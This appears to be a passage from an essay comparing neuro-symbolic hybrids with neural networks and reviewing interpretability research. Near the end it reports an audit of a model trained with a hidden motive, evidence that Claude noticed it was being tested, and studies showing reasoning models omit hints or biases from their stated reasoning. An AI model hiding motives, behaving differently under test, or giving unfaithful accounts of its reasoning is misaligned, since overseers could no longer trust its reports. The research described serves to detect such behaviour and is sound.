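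Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 172 papers from leading conferences and noticed a trend of testing new hybrids on toy tasks tailored to their strengths. On one benchmark, where systems must find missing links in a network of words, papers reported substantially different scores for the same purely neural models.

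### Fewer examples for questions about pictures

The best-known evidence that hybrids need less data comes from Mao and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with about 700,000 training questions. For a question such as "How many cubes are behind the red sphere?", their system translates the words into a short program:

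```
find the red sphere
find the objects behind it
keep the cubes
count them
```

Neural networks do the translating and estimate how red or cube-like each object is, and a symbolic procedure carries out the steps. The system learned what "red" looks like only from questions and their answers, without colour labels on the objects.

The hybrid answered 98.9% of the questions correctly when trained on a tenth of the data and 99.2% when trained on all of it. Purely neural systems lost much more accuracy when they had less data, but one of them, MAC, reached 98.9% with the full set. The symbolic part reduced the amount of training data needed but barely improved accuracy when all the data was available.

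The hybrid also began with more built in, because Mao and colleagues supplied a list of operations, such as filtering and counting, and a pretrained object detector. The list suited the test almost perfectly, since CLEVR's creators had generated the questions from programs built out of very similar operations. Nobody knows how many training examples a built-in counting operation replaces, so it is hard to say how much of the saving in examples came from better learning. No list of operations is known to be complete for questions about ordinary photographs.

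### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

Another argument for symbols concerns new combinations of familiar parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", a property they called systematicity. A symbolic system has this property because it represents John, Mary and loving as separate parts and combines them with one rule, so if it can build one sentence, it can also build the other.

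A network might also be systematic, but nothing about networks in general requires it. Someone could build one that responds to "John loves Mary" but not to "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could guarantee systematicity only by implementing a symbolic system, much as transistors implement a program, and that the symbols would then explain the ability.

Experiments can test that argument's prediction that ordinary training won't reliably make a network systematic. Behaviour can't settle the argument's other claim, because a network that passes every test might or might not contain symbols. A defender of networks can add that training itself could explain the ability, since a network that learned the two sentences separately would make more mistakes on new ones.

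Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the prediction by training networks to turn simple commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. When they chose the training commands at random, the networks got more than 99% of the remaining commands right. Then they trained networks on "jump" only on its own, along with many combinations of the other verbs. The best network got 1.2% right on new commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice".

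Those were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In 2023 the same two researchers reported the opposite result in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network*. They trained a small, standard transformer on a long series of miniature languages, each with its own invented words and rules. For each language, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations. In one test, made-up words such as "dax" stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. The 25 people tested followed the intended rules in about 81% of their answers, the network in about 82%, and GPT-4 in 58%.

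So a network doesn't need a built-in symbolic part to be systematic, and the 1988 prediction was wrong as a claim about what training can achieve. But Lake and Baroni wrote a program that generated all those miniature languages from rules. Their knowledge of what systematic behaviour looks like therefore reached the network through its training data, and in a strict comparison it counts as an input too.

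Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test with invented nouns showed that language models no longer have much trouble with unfamiliar words. Longer sequences have been harder, and the 2023 transformer still failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on. Marra and colleagues cite a hybrid that learned to add short numbers and then outperformed neural systems on longer ones. In 2025, the debate about length shifted to a children's puzzle.

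### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, but moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

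*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move without running code, and a program checked the list. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

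The researchers were surprised that, as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning even though the models were well below their output limit. They were also surprised that performance didn't improve when the prompt gave the complete method and the models only had to follow it.

Alex Lawsen quickly replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models were reaching limits on the length of their output, and sometimes wrote this in their answers. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also pointed out that another puzzle, River Crossing, cannot be solved with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but the test had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these versions.

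The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those items in a revised version. They replied that the models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a 12-disk solution, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

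Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working in turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. But the model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work, so the length of a solution is evidently not a reliable measure of a problem's difficulty.

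### The same puzzle with and without code

Lawsen also asked four models for a program instead of a list of moves. The puzzle had 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and the models did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise figure. A suitable program is short:

```
move(n, from, to, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, from, spare, to)
        print(n, from, to)
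        move(n - 1, spare, to, from)
```

To move eight disks, the five-line procedure moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the seven back on top. A person can read the procedure and convince themselves that it works for any number of disks.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately did not let the models use code. Models have probably seen programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi many times in training, so writing one might show only that they remember it. Excluding code is a sensible way to test what a network can do alone, much as a teacher might ask students to solve an integral by hand. But the results are no reason to think less of a system that can run the program, and running it is the better choice when the aim is to solve the puzzle.

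The evidence on how newer models perform without code is mixed. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine puzzles to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found sharp drops in performance, often of more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed on block-stacking problems, often by reasoning at length. Both papers date from April 2026, so neither covers the strongest models available at the end of that year.

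Utsho and colleagues take an abrupt drop in success as a sign of shallow pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. That inference doesn't hold for this puzzle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so success can drop abruptly even if accuracy per move stays constant. By their own formula, a model that gets each move right with probability *p* solves the whole puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves. With *p* at 99%, the model succeeds 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and almost never with ten.

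A constant error rate per move can't fully explain the results either. In Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95% of the puzzles, the same reliability per move would give about 66% with eight disks, but the model scored close to zero. It must have become less reliable per move as the puzzle grew.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed that problem by never letting a model make more than one move. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning, received the method, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. An ordinary program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. Under this voting rule with a lead of *k*, and assuming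 only one wrong alternative, the chance of accepting the right move is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

For an error rate of one in a thousand and a lead of three votes, the formula gives about one error in a billion. The system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

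The three experiments used different models, so any comparison is loose, but their results are consistent. Apple supplied the method and asked for one long answer, and the models failed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for short answers using Apple's basic prompts, and the model failed. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method, asked for one move at a time and added voting, and their system completed the million moves. People had worked out both the method and the division into steps, though, so this result is evidence that the system could carry out a plan, not that it could find one.

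A network trained for the task can also solve larger puzzles. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) tested a transformer with a specially structured input on puzzles of 6 to 25 disks. After 30 training examples, the transformer succeeded every time at every size, and after ten it succeeded at least 92% of the time.

### A robot arm with and without a planner

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University (2026) compared a hybrid with π0 on a simulated physical version of the Towers of Hanoi, with numbered blocks for disks and three areas of a table for pegs. π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements of a robot arm. They trained one version of π0 to respond to "Play Towers of Hanoi" and another to carry out single instructions from a planner whose plans were always correct.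 In the hybrid, a symbolic planner works out the moves, an object detector locates the blocks, and small neural networks control the arm.

| | VLA alone | VLA with correct plans | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

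The hybrid trained in 34 minutes and each VLA in about 40 hours. The energy figures for the VLAs cover only this extra training, not the much larger job of creating π0. With three blocks, the hybrid used about a tenth as much energy per attempt as the VLAs.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls this a conceptual replication of Apple's result, with a neural system again managing the small puzzle and breaking down on a larger one while the hybrid generalises far better. The table suggests a less interesting explanation for much of the gap. If the VLA gets 87% of single moves right and its errors are independent, it should complete seven in a row 38% of the time, and it managed 34%. The same calculation predicts 93% for the hybrid, which scored 95%. Duggan and colleagues attribute the three-block failures mainly to missed grasps and inaccurate positioning.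 So on the small puzzle, the hybrid won largely because its controllers were better at picking up blocks. The four-block result is harder to explain this way, because there the VLAs appeared to repeat the movements of the three-block game.

The VLAs and the hybrid didn't get the same inputs. The VLAs trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete games, while the hybrid trained on just 50 demonstrations of stacking one block, none of them a game. That favours the VLAs. But people gave the hybrid's demonstrations labels that linked one state to the next, and a program inferred the planning rules from them. Someone also supplied the starting position and the goal when the hybrid ran, whereas the VLA had to learn from its training what "Towers of Hanoi" meant.

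The official training script for π0 applied a conversion meant for absolute positions, although the Tufts data already recorded relative movements. Duggan and colleagues left the conversion on and say that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

Other robot experiments also favour hybrids. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), an earlier paper on the hybrid that Tufts used, reports that the neural systems used for comparison failed the Tower of Hanoi completely, even after 500 full demonstrations. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller with a symbolic plan on top. In a pilot study, the controller completed 57.9% of a set of long tasks after the first basic movement, compared with 40.9% for general-purpose VLAs.

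The largest gap was in simulated households. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that reads images collects a few relevant facts, and a symbolic search then finds the actions. This setup succeeded on 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, and small models in it were more reliable than much larger models used alone. But the larger models also had to infer what each action does, while the search had an explicit description of the actions.

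A robot may not need a hand-written planner. In *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a real robot arm completed the four-disk puzzle after learning from its own unguided play. Vector quantization replaces each list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed collection, so the system plans over discrete items learned in training. Marcus could fairly call this a learned hybrid, since people chose to make the items discrete but didn't decide what each one stands for.

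### A database against language models reading papers

In *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science*, D'Souza, Auer and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of atomic layer deposition and etching, which add or remove material in extremely thin layers. Reviews in this field contain long tables of temperatures, chemicals and results. The team turned 18 tables from nine reviews into entries in a public knowledge graph and wrote 33 questions about them, each with a matching formal query.

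They then compared answers from a program running the formal query on the database, a language model reading the original PDF, and a language model reading the curated table. The formal queries gave the most precise and repeatable answers. Models that read the PDFs often misread the tables or got numbers wrong. Models that read the curated table did much better but still didn't match the queries.

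The database could hardly have scored lower than the language models, because the researchers used the output of its queries as the answer key. The study therefore measures how closely a language model can reproduce the result of a database query. It doesn't measure how often curators copied a number incorrectly, and if a curator did, a model that read the correct number from the PDF would be marked wrong. The questions also mirrored the queries, so every question was about something the database had a column for.

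Still, the models improved a good deal when they got a clean table, so much of the trouble lay in reading the PDF. The three arrangements didn't include the obvious hybrid, in which a language model writes the formal query and the database answers it. All of this depends on people having curated the tables first. Three specialists judged the results useful, and anyone can trace an entry back to the paper it came from, which makes the entries easier to inspect whatever the accuracy scores are.

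### Experiments in which the hybrid gained nothing or lost

One hybrid in the Tufts experiment, the VLA given correct plans by a symbolic planner, did worse than the same kind of network without a planner. It succeeded on 59.6% of single moves, compared with 87% for the network alone, and never finished a game. Duggan and colleagues didn't expect this, because earlier work on π0 had found that breaking tasks into steps helped. They suggest that the network carried out varied instructions less precisely, while the version with one fixed command had partly memorised the whole game. In the four-block game, the planner's instruction was to put the top block in the middle, but the robot moved towards the right, as the three-block game requires.

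Hybrids have also done worse than purely neural systems on language tasks. In claim verification, a system has to decide whether evidence supports a statement. QA-NatVer, a hybrid, aligns phrases in the two texts, labels how each pair is related and combines the labels into a proof that a person can read. It was notably less accurate than SFAVEL, a purely neural system. Delvecchio and colleagues attribute this to QA-NatVer's small training set. SFAVEL needed no labelled examples because it learned from unlabelled text, which QA-NatVer couldn't use. This result runs against the usual view that hybrids have the advantage when labelled data is scarce.

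Another hybrid looks for misleading combinations of pictures and text. It estimates whether the image has been altered, whether it contradicts the text, and whether it comes from a different context, and labels the item fake if any of these is true. The rule is easy to understand, but the system scored a few points below a purely neural one. The neural system probably scored higher because it had a more advanced vision model, which made this comparison unfair to the hybrid. Other comparisons are unfair to the neural network.

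A third task is finding relations between people, places and organisations across a whole document. A hybrid called JMLR clearly beat the neural system it was compared with on one benchmark but only matched it on others. Lappin similarly found small gains from adding grammatical structure to BERT.

Symbolic knowledge can also do harm. Marra and colleagues, who work on hybrids, warn that wrong or overly strict constraints may lower performance or lead to answers unlike anything in the data. Such failures are probably more common than the literature suggests, because researchers who propose a new hybrid have little reason to publish the tasks on which it failed.

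### Small tasks with known rules

Nearly all of these tasks are small. The Tufts planner handled at most four blocks, and CLEVR's pictures contain objects of only three shapes. A symbolic search that is almost instant with four blocks can become impossibly slow in a kitchen with hundreds of objects, so success on small tasks is little evidence that the approach would work there. The purely neural systems might not work there either, and these experiments can't show which kind of system would do better.

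The designers also usually knew the right rules before they started. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi fit in one sentence, and CLEVR's creators had already published the operations behind its questions. The Tufts hybrid is a partial exception because a program inferred its planning rules from demonstrations. However, the program relied on human labels and worked in a world where a few rules are enough. Marcus is enthusiastic about the hybrid but concedes that it is "purpose-built", and he would prefer a general system that could work out what each situation needs. Davis and Marcus's robot waiter would need such a system, because nobody would have thought to write a rule about the cockroach.

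A more informative experiment would give both systems the same written rules, make some of the rules wrong, and change the task after the designers had finished. It would also test whether readable parts help people. Someone could read the Tufts hybrid's plan before the arm moved and stop the arm if the plan put a large block on a small one, but Duggan and colleagues measured success and energy, not whether readers would catch such a mistake.

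## Experiments that try to read the knowledge in neural networks

Minsky held that the knowledge in a network's coefficients is not accessible from outside. Researchers in a field called interpretability now test that claim. They can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain. It is harder to work out what the activations represent and whether the network uses them accordingly.

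### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts something a person cares about. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight language model with 28 layers. They had 400 short medical cases, 144 of which physicians had marked as hazards, such as an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. They ran each case through the model and averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens, which gave a list *h* of 3,584 numbers. Then they fitted a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the formula

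probability of a hazard = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

gave high values for the hazards and low values for the rest. They always tested the formula on cases they had left out when fitting it.

At layer 23 the probe had an AUROC of 98.2%, which is how often it gives a randomly chosen hazard a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless case.

The probe's accuracy does not establish that the model had recognised nearly every hazard, because the hazards were unevenly split between two sources. A physician wrote half of the cases and the other half came from real patients' messages, but 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician's half. A classifier that could only tell the two halves apart would score 83%. The probe also scored 95% at layer 3, where the network has done little processing, so much of the information it used may come from the wording of the cases.

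Even with perfect data, a probe shows only that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations. The network might never use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which activations help a language model recall single facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they ran the noisy version repeatedly, each time restoring one group of activations from the run without noise, to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of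 the subject's name.

Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix *W* in those layers as a lookup table that takes a list of numbers *k* standing for the subject and returns a list *v* standing for its properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the *v* that would lead the model to answer "Paris" and changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v*, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. In tests on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 96% of reworded prompts.

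The researchers had apparently found a piece of knowledge and rewritten it, which seemed to refute Minsky. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then compared the two steps in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* The strength of the noise test's result for a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. Evidently, an edit can override a fact without removing it from where it was stored.

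The edits also often failed to carry over to related facts. A model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also conclude that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested 5,000 edits for consequences like this and found that the editing methods often missed them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In a knowledge graph, correcting one triple also corrects the answer to every query that uses it. The edited models behaved more as if each fact were stored separately, at least in the models of that time.

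### Sparse features

Because networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each direction *d* is a feature, and each *f* measures how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the *f*s, so most are zero for any given token. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

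In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the output, which a probe alone can't establish.

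The sum evidently leaves out a lot that matters for the model's predictions, however. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones at a single layer, a language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

Researchers may not always need the second network. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire has argued that individual units are easier to interpret than most people assumed. In Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%, and most units had one identifiable job. Outsiders cannot check whether the same is true of large companies' unpublished designs.

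### Tracing a computation from Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is an attempt to show how a model's features work together on one prompt. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with sparse features that feed into later layers, and add a correction so that the output stays the same. A program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one and draws the result as a graph. People prune the graph, group similar features and label the groups.

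Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the simplified graph looks like this:

```
"Dallas"   →  Texas  ─────────┐
                              ├→  say Austin  →  "Austin"
"capital"  →  say a capital ──┘
```

Texas does not appear in the prompt. The model might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph does contain a weaker direct path. To test the longer path through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", whereas a network with only a memorised link would have had no Texas features to replace.

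When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths in parallel. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the final digits and has, in effect, a memorised entry for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

This partly answers the question of whether one network could learn several representations by itself. A uniform network holds the same two numbers in two forms that no programmer designed, one approximate and one exact, and each supplies what the other lacks. The example is small, though, and it contains nothing like the manager Minsky wanted, which would choose between representations when one fails.

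Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph it produces covers only part of the computation and doesn't show why the model attends to one earlier word and not another. Reading one graph for a short prompt could take hours.

In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) object to this whole line of research, arguing that interpretability researchers treat statistical artefacts as concrete things. This is a fair warning about labels, since a person gave the name "Texas" to a group of numbers after looking at examples. The objection has less force against the Sacramento result, because the swap changed the model's answer as the researchers had predicted.

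### Symbol-like parts that nobody built in

Lake and Baroni's transformer behaved systematically, but its behaviour could not show whether it contained symbols. Researchers can at least look for symbols by studying a network's internals.

Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues (2025) did so in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave language models sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow a pattern, such as this one:

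```
dax  wug  dax
fep  tiv  fep
lom  rud  ?
```

The answer is "lom", because each line has the form ABA. The researchers found attention heads (the transformer components that look back at earlier tokens) doing three successive jobs in the models. In early layers, some heads converted each token into something like a variable, A or B, according to whether it matched another token in its line. In middle layers, other heads predicted that A comes next. Heads in later layers then retrieved and output the token that A stood for on the current line. When the researchers transplanted activations from a prompt with the pattern ABB, the output changed as this account predicts.

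To use a variable, a network must also keep track of what belongs to it. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models sentences saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the models tag each person and the corresponding country by adding matching vectors. Swapping these tags made the models answer as if Alice and Bob had swapped homes.

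In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs and tracked how it learned to find a variable's value. In these programs one variable may take its value from another, as in *a* = 5, *b* = *a*, *c* = *b*, with unrelated assignments mixed in. The network at first output random numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and finally learned to follow the chain from *c* back to 5.

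These results support Browning and LeCun's view that a network can learn to manipulate symbols without a hand-built module. But the network's variables are harder to inspect than a logic program's because they aren't labelled. Researchers had to guess that they existed, design a task to isolate them and run interventions to confirm the guess. They also found the variables in tasks that were already written in symbols, so it isn't clear how much of a model's ordinary work depends on them.

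### Accurate predictions from a patchy model

A network can also predict very well without having found the structure behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its answers. A network that had picked up Newtonian mechanics should have led to

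*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where the *m*s are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The program found strange formulas instead, and different ones for different samples of solar systems.

The formula changed between samples, which suggests that the network had a collection of local rules, each good enough for some orbits. Kepler described orbits accurately without any idea of gravitational force, and the network may also have learned a different theory, but a single coherent theory should still lead to one formula.

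In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best one gave valid directions almost every time. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, its success rate fell to 67%. The street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist.

Both studies used networks trained on one narrow kind of data, so they don't establish that large language models are as patchy. But they do show why the Dallas result can't be generalized to everything a model knows about geography. A network may answer one question through a clean intermediate step and the next through a collection of local rules, and a good test score won't distinguish the two.

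### Translating activations into text

Probes test only for what researchers chose to look for, and researchers must interpret features one by one. A newer approach describes activations in ordinary sentences. In an early version, *LatentQA*, researchers trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training requires examples with known answers, which are hard to get because nobody knows what most activations contain.

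Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers with a round trip. They start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce *h* again. Training rewards both for a close match:

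activations → description in English → reconstructed activations

The score is the share of the variation in *h* that the reconstruction recovers. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the round trip raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

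The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code. The starting point and a penalty for drifting from it keep the descriptions in normal English, but the verbalizer still often invents details. One description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

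In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The descriptions of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to make it about a mouse, then used the reconstructor to adjust the activations to match. With a strong enough adjustment, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

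The descriptions have also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

In a more formal test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions also suggested that Claude registered that it was in a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. No one can check the 26% against a known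 answer, but one would expect the rate to be higher on a benchmark than in real conversations.

The descriptions probably cover the most accessible part of a model's processing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different technique to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The model can report this small set of concepts and reason flexibly with them, but a much larger share of its processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that each of these patterns corresponds to a word and that nobody designed them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version of the technique that more reliably picks up intermediate steps, of which Texas would be an example. A tool that finds words is well suited to this small set of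 concepts and may miss the automatic processing.

### Whether the readings help anyone predict behaviour

A good reading of a model should help someone predict what the model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain this line of code:

```
randomNum(max, min):  return floor(random() * max) + min
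```

With the values 10 and 2, the line gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

They built a prediction task from thousands of such experiments. A second AI system was given a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to estimate whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some predictors worked only from the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, descriptions like those above, or a system that answers questions about activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied or any of the three families of predictor. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better settings, but the tools still did not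 help.

The team includes several of the people who developed the description method, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. When they looked for its cause, they found that the tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but only 0.6% of the descriptions for changes that mattered contained an explicit statement that one caused the other. Someone who reads "parameter names" and "range from 2 to 9" in the same output has to guess that the names produced the mistake.

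The auditing game was easier in one respect, because training had given the model a single motive that caused dozens of odd behaviours. That may be why the descriptions helped in the game but not in the prediction task. The prediction task was also strict, because the predictor could not change any activations, and such changes provide the best evidence in circuit tracing.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

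Anyone can read the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. This chain of thought is a representation in Minsky's sense, because the model reads it back and uses it, but it may not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which does not match the two paths in its graph.

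Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of opposite questions to test whether models' stated reasoning is faithful. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. A typical explanation was that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the Salar is in Argentina, in the Southern. When they reversed the question, the answer should have been yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case on the grounds that "south of" means little for places so far apart. None of its explanations mentioned that the order of the names had affected the answer.

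The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
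| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistency may arise because different wordings lead the model to retrieve different facts, in which case its stated reasoning might still be the real basis for its answers. However, they could partly predict the bias from the model's activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation.

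*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and examined only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The first study's 0.04% is not the rate at which Claude's reasoning misleads, because it is a share of all the questions, including the great majority on which the model was consistent. The newer percentages cover only cases where something had already influenced the model, so they are more relevant to a reader who suspects that something has swayed an answer.

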